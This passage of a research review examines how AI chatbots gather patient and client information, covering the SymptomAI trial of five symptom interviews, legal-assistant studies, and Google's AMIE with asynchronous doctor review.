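Medical training probably makes such checks easier. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students probably knew which findings mattered and could recognise the diseases a model suggested. But the two trials used different cases and tasks, so comparing them can't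 isolate the effect of training.

### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now badly out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the tested model and that current ones were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions would address the first loss more directly than the second. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates AI in medicine, objected that people may ask about invented symptoms differently from their own. Having real symptoms could make people's questions better or worse, because someone in pain knows where it hurts without having to remember a written description, but may also be frightened or in a hurry.

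No replication with human participants and 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. The closest is a much larger Chinese trial, which compared laypeople using DeepSeek's models with others using a search engine. The registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but the results do not appear to be public. The trial also compares people's answers with their own first guesses, which would show more directly how the chatbot changed their answers.

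Simulated patients are a poor substitute for human participants in testing. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. How often it did so in a given scenario was also unrelated to how often they did. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

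Subject to that caution, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how 2026 models handle a badly framed complaint. The researchers wrote four cases in which the patient opens with a vague message and the danger emerges over later turns. In July 2026 they ran each case once on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. Eight of the 12 first replies asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, so newer models do seem to ask. But several of those replies also gave advice, and a patient may stop reading once the advice seems good enough.

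One of these patients wrote about vomiting and suggested food poisoning. The patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, so diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication, was possible. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply. In the one case that opened with an alarming symptom, chest pain, all three began with emergency warnings and asked questions. The patient's opening words therefore still seemed to matter a great deal.

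Hua and colleagues then added a standing instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. Self-care advice in the first reply fell from 9 runs to none, and all 12 first replies asked at least three relevant questions. However, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines, which could have revealed the decisive fact. The summary of the instruction lists age, location, severity, timing and danger signs among the things to ask about, but not medicines.

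*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage that included GPT-5.5, found a similar weakness. Even with a prompt designed to help, the models recognised only 33.5% of the cases in which they needed more information before advising. There is also evidence that other people's framing can mislead a newer product, ChatGPT Health. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which some accounts mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this shifted the advice, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The estimate is imprecise, but even the low end of the interval is a large effect.

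### Which facts people leave out of a legal case

Legal clients have the same difficulty knowing which facts matter. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 16 Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students, wrote up civil cases for a legal assistant. For each of 50 real cases, a student read the facts and the plaintiff's claims for two minutes, then described the case from memory as the plaintiff and asked whether the court would support the claims. Two legal experts had already identified two key details in each case, one for each point in dispute.

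The law students included 86.6% of the key details and the students without legal training included 68.1%, in accounts of similar length. Each group wrote 400 accounts. At least one key detail was missing from 83 of the law students' accounts and 176 of the other group's.

In one account, the plaintiff had taken a neighbour's sheep after it ate the crops. The police mediated and both sides signed a document. The neighbour later took 500 bundles of cornstalks, and the plaintiff asked whether to sue for their value. The model Kimi-K2.5 told the plaintiff to sue, although it was unclear from the account whether the document had given the cornstalks to the neighbour.

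The researchers gave the incomplete accounts to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, and used another model to classify the replies. Between 4.2% and 7.3% of replies explicitly said that the information was insufficient, and another 27.4% to 34.7% discussed how the outcome would depend on the missing facts. But 34.4% to 41.3% simply predicted the verdict, which Zhang, Li and colleagues call irresponsible. In their main experiment, newer models predicted verdicts somewhat better on average after questioning a simulated client, but still much worse than when they had the full facts.

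The pilot supports the explanation that people leave facts out because they don't know which ones matter. But law students may also remember legally important facts better after two minutes' reading, whereas real clients have lived through their cases and are less likely to forget what they signed. The 800 accounts also came from only 16 people.

Its results bear on a disagreement in medicine about how to fix the problem. Bean told the New York Times that users should not have to craft the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues for teaching the public how to use commercial AI tools. The law students' lead suggests that knowledge helps, but even while studying the subject at university, they left a key detail out of about a fifth of their accounts.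 Lessons for the public could probably pass on only a few general habits, such as mentioning any medicine started recently, which would have been enough for the sleepless patient.

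## Who chooses the interview questions: Google's trial of five symptom interviews

Patients who don't know which facts matter could learn what to mention, or the AI could ask for those facts. Google researchers tested the second approach on people's own symptoms, whereas participants in the Oxford trial had acted out written cases. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial inside the Fitbit app that ran in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five interviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash conducted all five, and only the system prompt differed.

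### The five interviews

- *User-led.* The prompt told the model to respond to symptoms as it normally would and to list conditions that might match. It could ask questions, but nothing required it to.
- *Fixed standard questions.* The model worked through eight questions based on those that medical schools teach. They covered what the symptoms were and when they began, how severe and how frequent they were, what made them better, what made them worse, other medical conditions, risk factors, and the effect on daily life.
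- *Flexible standard questions.* The model covered much the same topics in its own words and could drop questions that made no sense, such as where in the body someone feels tired.
- *Free questions with a running diagnosis.* The model chose its own questions and offered five possible causes at every turn.
- *Free questions with a final diagnosis.* The model chose its own questions but named possible causes only at the end.

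The two standard interviews were more alike than a reader would expect from their names. Breda and colleagues describe the fixed questions as the same whatever the participant said, but the prompt included an instruction not to ask for information the model already had. The prompts for all four AI-led interviews limited the model to two questions at a time and required five possible diagnoses at the end.

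### Which conversations counted

The main measure was top-5 accuracy, the share of cases in which the AI's list of five possible diagnoses included the one the participant had received from a healthcare provider. Participants reported that diagnosis in the app, either right after the conversation or two weeks later. By the end of the trial, 1,228 people, about 9% of the total, had supplied a usable diagnosis. Three family physicians reviewed the 517 cases available when their work began, and the comparison of the five interviews is based on those cases.

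The reference diagnosis is therefore a patient's account of what a provider concluded. The researchers did not check it against medical records, and they acknowledge that some participants may have reported a mistaken or outdated diagnosis. Such errors probably lower the scores in every group without favouring any, since the researchers assigned the interviews at random.

The selection of conversations is harder to dismiss because it happened after random assignment. The researchers kept only conversations in which the participant had written at least ten words, and used a Gemini model to remove those with too little information for any medical assessment. If user-led conversations were removed more often, those that remained would be better framed than the typical user-led conversation, and the trial would understate the benefit of AI-led questions.

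### All four AI-led interviews did better

Each AI-led interview was significantly more accurate than the user-led one. Breda and colleagues report a separate test for each, but give combined percentages for the two standard interviews and for the two free ones.

| Interview | Who chose the questions | Top-5 accuracy | p-value against user-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard questions | People, in advance | 77.5% (both standard interviews) | 0.003 |
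| Flexible standard questions | People, in advance | 77.5% (both standard interviews) | below 0.001 |
| Free, running diagnosis | The model | 72.1% (both free interviews) | 0.003 |
| Free, final diagnosis | The model | 72.1% (both free interviews) | 0.022 |

The researchers report an average advantage of 27.57% over the user-led interview, but don't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The gap is large either way, with an implied accuracy for the user-led interview of about 59% if the figure is relative and about 47% if it is in percentage points.

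Some of the gap may come from the number of conditions listed. The user-led prompt set no length for its "list of potential matching conditions", while the other four required five. A shorter list is less likely to include the right diagnosis. Breda and colleagues don't separate this effect from the effect of the questions.

The gap may also be smaller for today's chatbots. The newer models that Hua and colleagues tested usually asked questions in their first reply, although Breda and colleagues write that all major consumer products leave the user in charge of what to mention. Gemini 2.0 was Google's latest model when the trial began and is now well out of date.

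### Human-written questions against free questioning

The standard interviews were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than the free ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.235). The paper gives no confidence interval, but its figures match 162 correct lists out of 209 for the standard interviews and 160 out of 222 for the free ones. Those counts would give a 95% interval from about 3 points in favour of free questioning to about 14 points in favour of the human-written questions.

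Breda and colleagues conclude that the two approaches perform similarly. The data are compatible with that, but also with a difference that would matter to patients. A difference of 5.4 points would mean that one more patient in every 18 had the right diagnosis on the list. The trial does make it unlikely that free questioning is much better than a standard list of questions.

The comparison also mixes the choice of questions with instructions about the diagnosis. Both free prompts told the model to prioritise "specificity over prevalence", meaning it should look for the condition that best fitted the person's particular combination of symptoms. The prompt with the running diagnosis added that this applied even to less common causes. The standard prompts didn't include this instruction. Most people who describe symptoms to an app have a common condition, so the instruction could have lowered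 the free interviews' accuracy even if their questions were just as good.

Breda and colleagues also do not report how far the questions in the two kinds of interview overlapped. A language model was presumably trained on many medical textbooks, so even with a free choice it may ask much of what a medical school would have told it to ask. If the questions overlapped heavily, similar accuracy would be unsurprising, and it would be little evidence of what happens when a model departs from standard practice.

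A separate part of the study used a written questionnaire instead of an AI interviewer. The researchers gave 1,509 members of a survey panel a fixed set of questions, including which medicines they had been taking, and a model produced a diagnosis list from the answers. According to the paper's tables, the model's top-5 accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 72.6% for all 1,228 usable app conversations, including the user-led ones. (The paper's text swaps the two figures.) The panel members already had their diagnoses when they described their symptoms, which may have helped them pick out the relevant ones. Still, the result suggests that a good form can collect much of the information needed for a diagnosis.

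### Approving the questions in advance

The standard interviews resemble a form of oversight that a clinic could adopt, although no professional approved anything during the trial. A doctor would read a question list once, correct it, and let the AI use it with every patient. The trial suggests that a clinic would lose little or no diagnostic accuracy by requiring such a list, but it does not show that a doctor's approval would improve the diagnoses.

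The main attraction of a list is that a reviewer can find a gap before it affects anyone. None of the fixed list's eight questions is about which medicines the patient takes, and the flexible list has the same gap. The fixed list mentions medicines only as an example of something that might have made the symptoms better or worse, and the sleepless patient does not know that the steroid is making the insomnia worse. Its question about other medical conditions might reveal the steroid indirectly, if the patient mentions the illness it is for.

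A doctor could easily miss this, because both lists cover the history of the present illness and doctors normally ask about medicines in another part of the consultation. A reviewer might approve the list assuming someone would ask about them later, but in this trial the interview went straight to a diagnosis. A reviewer who notices the gap can close it for every later patient by adding one question. Even a short list needs careful reading. The prompt for the fixed interview refers to "the 10 questions below" but lists eight.

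Reading a few finished conversations would help too. In one that a clinician rated as high quality, the participant described an urgent need to urinate, lower abdominal pain and cloudy urine. The model's questions covered timing, severity, fever, other conditions and risk factors, and it correctly ranked a urinary tract infection first. Its fourth suggestion, an ovarian cyst, began with "If you are female". The interview had not established the participant's sex, which also affects how likely an infection is.

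An approved list of questions is a disadvantage when a case does not fit it. The standard prompts barred the model from discussing anything unrelated to the listed questions and instructed it to steer participants back if they strayed. A doctor can leave the list to follow up on something unexpected. An AI that is free to choose its questions can too, but the professional cannot know in advance whether it will, and has to read the transcripts to find out.

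Even with a perfect list, the model still controls much of the framing. It judges whether an answer is detailed enough. The fixed interview allowed two questions in each of six turns, so a model that asked all eight listed questions had room for only four follow-ups and had to choose where to use them. It also wrote the summary and the diagnoses. Like the developers, the reviewer can decide what the AI asks every patient but does not learn what any particular patient replies. Approval is therefore best suited to catching errors that recur, such as never asking about medicines, and cannot catch one patient's misunderstanding of a question.

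Top-5 accuracy is also a poor measure of what a cautious reviewer would want from a list. Like information gain, it gives little weight to questions about red flags. The published comparison of the interviews does not cover missed emergencies.

### Doctors who could not ask anything

Breda and colleagues also conclude that SymptomAI's diagnoses were more accurate than doctors'. For each of the 517 conversations, two of the three physicians read the transcript, with the AI's diagnoses removed, and wrote their own lists of five diagnoses without looking anything up. The third then ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them. *SymptomAI*, a shorter account on Google's research blog (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), reports that the AI's list came first in 53.3% of cases. By chance, it would have come first in a third of them.

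The AI's lists also included the reported diagnosis more often, with an odds ratio of 2.56. In a paired comparison like this one, that means only the AI listed the diagnosis in about two and a half cases for every case in which only the doctor did.

The paper is less clear about whether the physicians made these accuracy judgements blind. The results section describes them as blind to who had written each list, but according to the methods section, the researchers revealed the AI's list after the ranking and before the physician compared all three lists with the reported diagnosis. Any resulting bias is probably small, because deciding whether two diagnoses match leaves less room for bias than ranking lists by quality.

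The larger problem is that the doctors could not ask questions. They diagnosed from an interview led by the AI or the participant, and both papers acknowledge that doctors might have gathered different information themselves. The results suggest that this mattered. When the doctors felt confident in their own lists, they did about as well as the AI. The AI did better when they were neutral or unsure, which is when a doctor in a consultation would normally ask something else. The trial shows that the AI was better at diagnosing from an incomplete conversation, which is a useful ability but narrower than being better than doctors at diagnosing patients.

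Breda and colleagues reply that the AI also did better on the conversations that the physicians rated as most complete. This is a reasonable defence, but a reader can only judge completeness from what is on the page. An account of six bad nights that gives their timing, severity and effect on work looks complete even if it omits that the patient is taking a steroid.

The review form asked the physicians which crucial extra questions they would have put to the participant, and their answers could help settle this. The paper does not summarise those answers, but Google is releasing the conversations and the physicians' evaluations to qualified researchers, who could check how often a doctor wanted to know something that the AI had not asked.

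A doctor who reviews a finished AI interview is in much the same position as these physicians, except that the doctor can usually see the AI's diagnosis. Working from the transcript alone, the physicians were less accurate on average than the system the doctor would be checking. This is an argument for letting the reviewing doctor contact the patient.

### Getting people to answer

An approved question doesn't help if the patient ignores it. In a conversation that a clinician rated as poor, the participant's first message was "Fatigue". The model replied with a list of questions, and the participant wrote "Headache". After more questions, the participant added that the fatigue had lasted about a year. The model then gave a general list of causes, including thyroid disorders and the side effects of medicines, but it never asked which medicines the participant took. The participant's reported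 diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder.

In an earlier Google project, *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) looked at whether people are willing to answer an AI's questions. They developed the Wayfinding AI, which asks for relevant details about a health question. SymptomAI's free interviews drew on the Wayfinding AI. In the randomised part of their work, 130 people used both the Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for a health question of their own. In the conversations participants chose to share, the Wayfinding AI's first reply contained a clarifying question 87.7% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary model.

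Participants were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI's helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it fitted their situation, how well it understood their goals, and how efficiently it gave them an answer. When they compared the two directly, they preferred it on the first four but had no clear preference on efficiency or for future use. Only the Wayfinding AI showed its answers in a separate column, so the ratings reflect the layout as well as the questions.

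Nobody checked whether the Wayfinding AI's answers were correct. The study is evidence that people will tolerate an interview, and even like it, but it doesn't show that the interview makes the advice more accurate. SymptomAI is the better source on accuracy.

Sayres and colleagues developed the layout from three smaller interview studies, in which they found that the way questions were presented could affect whether people answered at all. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before giving any answer. In the second, the AI placed its questions inconsistently within long replies, and only one participant answered any of them directly. Another took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". A professional who approves a question list would therefore need to see how the questions appear on the patient's screen.

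Repeating a question can help too. One participant in the first study asked only for the normal range of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. In its first reply, the AI asked three questions, the last about medical conditions and medicines. The participant answered only the first, giving a platelet count well above normal. Three replies later, the AI asked about medicines again, and the participant mentioned taking hydroxyurea every day. This drug lowers the platelet count, so it changed the meaning of the result.

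### Supplying documents instead of asking

Developers can also try to improve an assistant by giving it more reference material. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, tested this with wound care. They asked 73 skin cancer patients to practise a 14-step dressing procedure on a mock wound while a voice assistant, secretly operated by a researcher, gave instructions and answered questions. The patients asked 171 questions. Of the 160 that needed an answer, 67 depended on information the procedure could not supply, such as what the patient was holding ("Is this the tape?") or had already done.

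The researchers then put the same questions to seven language models in three conditions. Given only the conversation so far, the models made an error in 68% of replies on average. Adding the full procedure reduced this to 63%, and adding a four-page handout on care after surgery reduced it to 55%. GPT-4o, one of the seven models, marked the replies. In a sample that people also marked, it agreed with them about 84% of the time on whether a reply contained an error, and it was no more lenient with its own replies.

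The procedure also introduced a new kind of mistake. Because the models now had the next step, they began to move patients on before anything showed that the current one was finished. When one patient who was supposed to be washing their hands asked "Do I do it?", GPT-4o without the procedure simply said yes. With the procedure, it also told the patient about the next step, placing the supplies on the counter. The researchers checked these cases by hand and found 35 replies that jumped ahead only with the procedure and 7 that did so only without it.

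The extra context consisted of documents rather than facts from the patient, which limits what it could fix. An AI can learn from a reference book that steroids cause insomnia, but it needs the patient or their records to find out that the patient started taking steroids last week. Jumping ahead could also be a problem with approved question lists, because an AI that knows the next question may move on to it before the patient has properly answered the last one. Neither Bali and colleagues nor Breda and colleagues tested for this.

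Explicit warnings only partly helped. Bali and colleagues repeated the test on six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and told them not to assume anything they couldn't see and not to advance early. Errors still appeared in 47.5% of replies on average, and in 28.1% for the best combination of model and context. The reference answers, which the researchers wrote with a medical professional, often gave the patient a way to check a missing fact. For example, when a patient asked whether a dressing was the right size, the answer was that it should completely cover the wound.

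## An AI takes the history and a doctor signs off: Google's simulated clinic

Participants in Google's SymptomAI trial received the AI's list of diagnoses without a doctor checking it first. Another Google team has tested guardrailed AMIE, a version of its medical interviewer that requires such a check, and presented it in July 2025. Guardrailed AMIE questions the patient but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A doctor later reads the case and decides what to tell the patient.

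The team calls this asynchronous oversight. Its main advantage is that no doctor has to be available during the interview. With Mo, an earlier chat assistant on the telehealth platform Alan, a general practitioner had to rate every reply within 15 minutes, so the service could only grow as fast as its supply of doctors.

### From the first question to the signed message

Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, outline the process. Three AI agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash prepare the case, and a doctor finishes it:

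1. The first agent asks broad questions about the symptoms and the patient's medical history.
2. It forms an initial differential diagnosis and asks targeted questions to test it.
3. It summarises what it has learned, asks the patient to confirm the summary, takes any remaining questions and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.
4. Throughout the interview, a second agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains advice tailored to the patient, the agent rewrites it, with up to three attempts per reply.
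5. A third agent writes a structured note in the format doctors use to hand over patients. It covers the patient's account, any measurements, the possible diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. The agent then drafts a message to the patient.
6. The doctor opens the note, the draft message and the full transcript on a review screen, edits whatever needs changing, and either sends the message or asks for another consultation.

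In one interview, a patient asked whether her symptoms could mean cancer. AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would assess her case.

The guardrail restricts what AMIE tells the patient, but not what it asks or what it concludes in the note. In the second step, AMIE chooses questions to test diagnoses it has already generated. A doctor who suspects something else may find little in the transcript to confirm or rule it out. The doctor makes the final decision, but AMIE has done most of what Schön calls setting the problem.

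### Sixty acted cases

The team tested the system in a simulated clinic modelled on the exams in which medical students interview actors. An examination centre wrote 60 cases, each with an answer key giving the correct diagnosis, the recommended next steps and ten red flags to ask about. Half of the conditions were ones that UK guidance expects a physician associate to handle.

For each case, the same actor was interviewed three times by text chat, once by AMIE, once by a primary care doctor, and once by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who treat patients under varying degrees of medical supervision). The 20 doctors who did these interviews had about five years' experience or less, and the 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants had somewhat more. Like AMIE, all of these clinicians could not give advice during the interview and had to write the same kind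 of note and message afterwards.

Another 20 primary care doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience and had supervised colleagues before, reviewed the cases. They didn't know whether AMIE or a person had done the interview, and the team told them to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. Then 19 independent doctors rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions. They didn't know who had done the interview either, but unlike the reviewers, they had the answer key. AMIE's notes were much longer than the others, so some reviewers and raters may have guessed which were AMIE's.

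### How thorough the interviews were

AMIE covered more of the red flags than either human group.

| Share of red flags, interviews or cases | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flags covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
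| Message approved by the reviewer, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis improved by the reviewer's edits | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The third row comes from an automatic marker that, like AMIE, ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. This could have favoured AMIE, although the human raters also preferred AMIE's diagnoses. Stutz and Harris caution that the results in the second row depend on a single rating per case, and that raters in earlier studies often disagreed about what counts as individual advice. The raters judged that none of AMIE's interviews definitely contained such advice, compared with 15% of the doctors'.

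These figures don't show that AMIE is a better interviewer than a doctor at work. Doctors learn to connect each question to a possible diagnosis and to advise patients as they go, but in this study they had to type their questions and keep their conclusions to themselves. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared an earlier AMIE with 20 primary care doctors who worked without these limits. AMIE diagnosed about as accurately from the doctors' interviews as from its own, and more accurately than the doctors in both cases. They concluded that AMIE and the doctors were roughly equal at gathering information, but that AMIE was better at interpreting it. The limits may explain much of the doctors' poor results in the later study.

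### Noticing a question that nobody asked

Each case had ten red flags, and AMIE left between three and four of them unasked on average. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants left nearly five, and the doctors left six. The team points out that even a very good clinician would not ask about all ten, because the examiners deliberately made their lists broad. AMIE or a clinician can therefore skip a red flag without making a mistake, but the reviewer then has no answer on a point the examiners thought important.

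Reviewers are better placed to find errors in what the note contains. AMIE sometimes confabulated, writing a note that did not match the interview, about as often as the human clinicians misremembered theirs. In one case, it overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The team found that reviewing doctors consistently corrected such errors, which a doctor can do by comparing the note with the transcript.

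When AMIE omits a question, the reviewer has nothing to compare. To notice that AMIE never asked the sleepless patient about new medicines, the reviewer has to think of new medicines independently while reading a fluent account that suggests other causes. That takes much of the same thinking as conducting the interview. Anchoring probably makes it harder, because the note also contains a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons for each. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reviewer has the power to reject the case but may lack the epistemic access to know when to do so.

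The note's structure helps a little. It has separate entries for past illnesses, surgery, medicines and allergies, and the AI must write "N/A" where the interview supplied no information. If AMIE never asked about medicines, the "N/A" there would probably alert the doctor. But if AMIE had asked only about long-term medicines, the sleepless patient's entry would look complete.

The wording of an entry can also leave unclear whether AMIE asked. In the note for a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain, the entry on whether the pain spread was "No radiation mentioned". A hurried reader could take that as a "no" from the patient, when it may only mean it never came up.

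In the same woman's case, a red flag emerged almost by accident. According to the answer key, she probably had a stomach or intestinal ulcer. AMIE asked about food, weight, bowel movements, family history and medicines, but not about bleeding. When it summarised the case and asked whether it had missed anything, she said her vomit had looked as if it had coffee grounds in it, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach.

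The nurse practitioner or physician assistant who interviewed the same character asked directly about blood in her vomit or stool. The answer also included black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding that is missing from AMIE's summary.

AMIE deserves credit for its closing question, because without it the reviewing doctor could have received a long, careful history that did not mention bleeding. But the patient was an actor working from a written case, and the team had told actors to raise concerns. The Oxford trial suggests that a real patient might not know that such a detail matters.

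AMIE also dropped a fact it had elicited. The woman said she took ibuprofen for headaches. Ibuprofen can cause ulcers and make them bleed, but AMIE left it out of the summary it read back to her. The message the doctor approved advised her to avoid spicy food, large meals and alcohol while she waited for tests, but did not mention ibuprofen. The doctor did add a useful paragraph on when to go straight to hospital. So a reviewer can miss a fact even when it is in the transcript, although careful reading would at least reveal it.

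For comparison, the plan in the human clinician's note included avoiding ibuprofen and similar painkillers, even though the woman had not mentioned taking any in that interview. A clinician who routinely considers these painkillers whenever an ulcer is likely can make up for not asking about them. But the message the reviewing doctor approved left out the advice, so she would not have received it there either.

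Reviewers who noticed a gap could send the message or request another text consultation, but they could not phone the patient. In later interviews with seven of the reviewers, the doctors asked to be able to call patients back directly, order tests and call an ambulance. They also said they would always want to verify certain red flags themselves.

Reviewers did not seem to respond strongly to missing red-flag questions. They approved the same share of messages from AMIE as from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who had left out more of these questions. This is weak evidence, since the notes also differed in other ways and many of the missing questions may not have affected the decision. A direct test would remove a decisive question from a good interview and count how many reviewers noticed, but the team did not run one.

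### What the reviewing doctors changed

The doctors approved AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, with or without edits, and requested another consultation in the other four. But they believed half of AMIE's plans needed a clinically significant change, and they often added urgent tests or a recommendation for a higher level of care. They also shortened the notes, for example by removing AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses.

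Their edits rarely improved the diagnosis. Across AMIE's 60 cases, diagnostic quality rose in 4, fell in 13 (21.7%) and stayed the same in 43, so it failed to improve in 93.3%. If an edit that changed the rating were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. The harm could therefore be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

Edits to the plan tended to make AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up arrangements better. The independent doctors compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or the plans.

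The independent doctors also judged the reviewers' final decisions, and found them appropriate in only 50.0% of AMIE's cases, compared with 40.0% and 28.3% for the two human groups. In another 43.3% of AMIE's cases, they thought the reviewer had either changed a message that was already good or left something uncorrected. In the remaining 6.7%, or four cases, they thought the interview had not provided enough information for a decision. (The paper's appendix mentions only one such case.) Even with the answer key, they seldom thought that missing information should have stopped the reviewer from sending a message.

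A final rating covered the quality of the whole process, including the review. The raters scored AMIE's cases favourably 68.3% of the time and "poor" or worse 20% of the time. "Poor" meant that the reviewer failed to correct a clinically significant error or made a wrong decision. The middle score, "fair", meant that the reviewer corrected a significant error. Those percentages leave 7 cases for "fair" and 12 for "poor" or worse, so reviewers left a serious error uncorrected or made a wrong decision more often than they corrected a serious error.

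That comparison is rough, because the raters can't have applied the definitions strictly. A favourable score required a correct decision by the reviewer, yet the raters scored 68.3% of the cases favourably and judged only half of the decisions appropriate.

### Whether there was much to correct

These results may mean that little needed correcting. According to the automatic marker, AMIE's list contained the correct diagnosis in 91.7% of cases, which left only five in which a reviewer could have added it. A rating that starts near the top also has more room to fall than to rise. The same reviewers, using the same screen, improved the diagnosis in 12 of the doctors' cases and 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', so they could evidently help when the original diagnosis was weaker.

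The other reading is that the review itself added little. This reading has more support outside diagnosis. The automatic marker found only 38.5% of the answer key's next steps in AMIE's plans, slightly more than in the human groups' plans. So the reviewers had plenty to add, and many of them tried, but the raters did not see a reliable improvement.

A third possibility, which fits both sets of results, is that reviewers pull every case towards their own level, improving weak work and damaging strong work. The team notes a related possibility, regression towards the mean, in which unusually good or bad scores tend to become more ordinary when measured again. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI that found a similar pattern. Collaboration improved results when the people were better than the model and made them worse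 when the model was better.

Asynchronous oversight gives the doctor control over the interpretation but removes the doctor from the questioning. If Tu and colleagues are right that AMIE gathered information about as well as the doctors and interpreted it better, the doctor has the most influence at the stage where AMIE needs the least help. A doctor who could question the patient further might contribute facts that AMIE did not have, rather than only a second opinion on the same transcript.

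Medical Economics, a trade magazine, goes further and raises the possibility that doctors who oversee AI-assisted care make it worse. The AMIE results give that idea some support for the ranking of diagnoses, but they are a poor basis for removing the doctor. Reviewers often corrected invented details and added warnings to go to hospital, and the ratings of diagnostic quality do not measure the value of those changes. The study also had only 60 cases, too few to reveal much about rare disasters. An AI error that occurs in one case in 100 would not appear in more than half of studies this size.

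The evidence suggests that AMIE's diagnoses needed few corrections, but the reviewers could not reliably identify which ones needed them. Its plans needed more corrections, and the reviewers did not reliably make them.

### The time a review takes

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took a doctor about 40% less time than a full consultation. The consultation times come from a separate study by Tu and colleagues, with different doctors and cases. Those consultations were typed, a format Tu and colleagues describe as unfamiliar to the doctors, so the saving compared with an ordinary spoken appointment could be smaller. The saving would also shrink whenever the reviewer had to contact the patient.

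AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than those from the human groups, probably because its notes were longer. The doctors interviewed found the editing mentally demanding. They often felt they had to write for several readers at once, including the patient, other clinicians and billing staff. They also wanted the patient's account in bullet points instead of a dense paragraph.

A shorter note is quicker to check but may leave out the detail that would make a doctor suspicious, while a longer one takes up attention the doctor could spend thinking about what is missing. The team found no significant correlation between note length and the quality ratings, but it did not measure whether length affected how well reviewers noticed unasked questions.

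### Untrained reviewers and acted patients

The team says the study does not reproduce any existing form of medical supervision. The team designed the workflow around what AI systems do well, and none of the clinicians had been trained in it. The interviewers had never practised taking a history without giving advice, and the reviewers had only general instructions. Stutz and Harris write that the study therefore probably underestimates clinicians' abilities considerably, and that its results do not mean AMIE is better than they are.

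The screen also didn't show reviewers whether the patient was in an emergency department or a family practice, or which tests were available there. A reviewer and an independent rater who imagined different settings could have disagreed about an edit even if each made a sensible recommendation for the setting they had in mind. This may explain some of the edits the raters disliked, but the study can't show how many.

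Actors with written cases cannot fully substitute for patients, and 60 constructed cases are not representative of a clinic's work. Google has since had AMIE interview real patients before their appointments at a clinic in Boston. The simulated clinic also tested only one interview per case. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes Google's earlier work extending AMIE to consult clinical guidelines and plan treatment over several visits.

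Training could plausibly improve the reviews. For example, reviewers could learn to read only the patient's main complaint and write down the questions they would ask before opening the AI's note. They could then compare their list with the transcript. This would take some of the time the workflow saves, and it would work only for questions the doctor still knows to ask.

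## AI interviews before real appointments at a Boston clinic

At a primary care practice in Boston, real patients chatted with AMIE and then saw a clinician. The clinician was free to ask everything again, unlike the reviewing doctors in Google's simulated clinic, who could not speak to the patients whose cases they approved. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the first 100 patients to complete a chat. The practice belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital, and the study ran from April to November 2025.

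### From the chat to the chart review

Each patient had booked an urgent appointment about a single complaint, and the clinic's staff had already decided that the patient did not need emergency care. The researchers excluded people known to be pregnant, people with mental health complaints, and anyone who could only take part on a phone. They paid participants $25 at first, then raised the payment to $50 because recruitment was slow.

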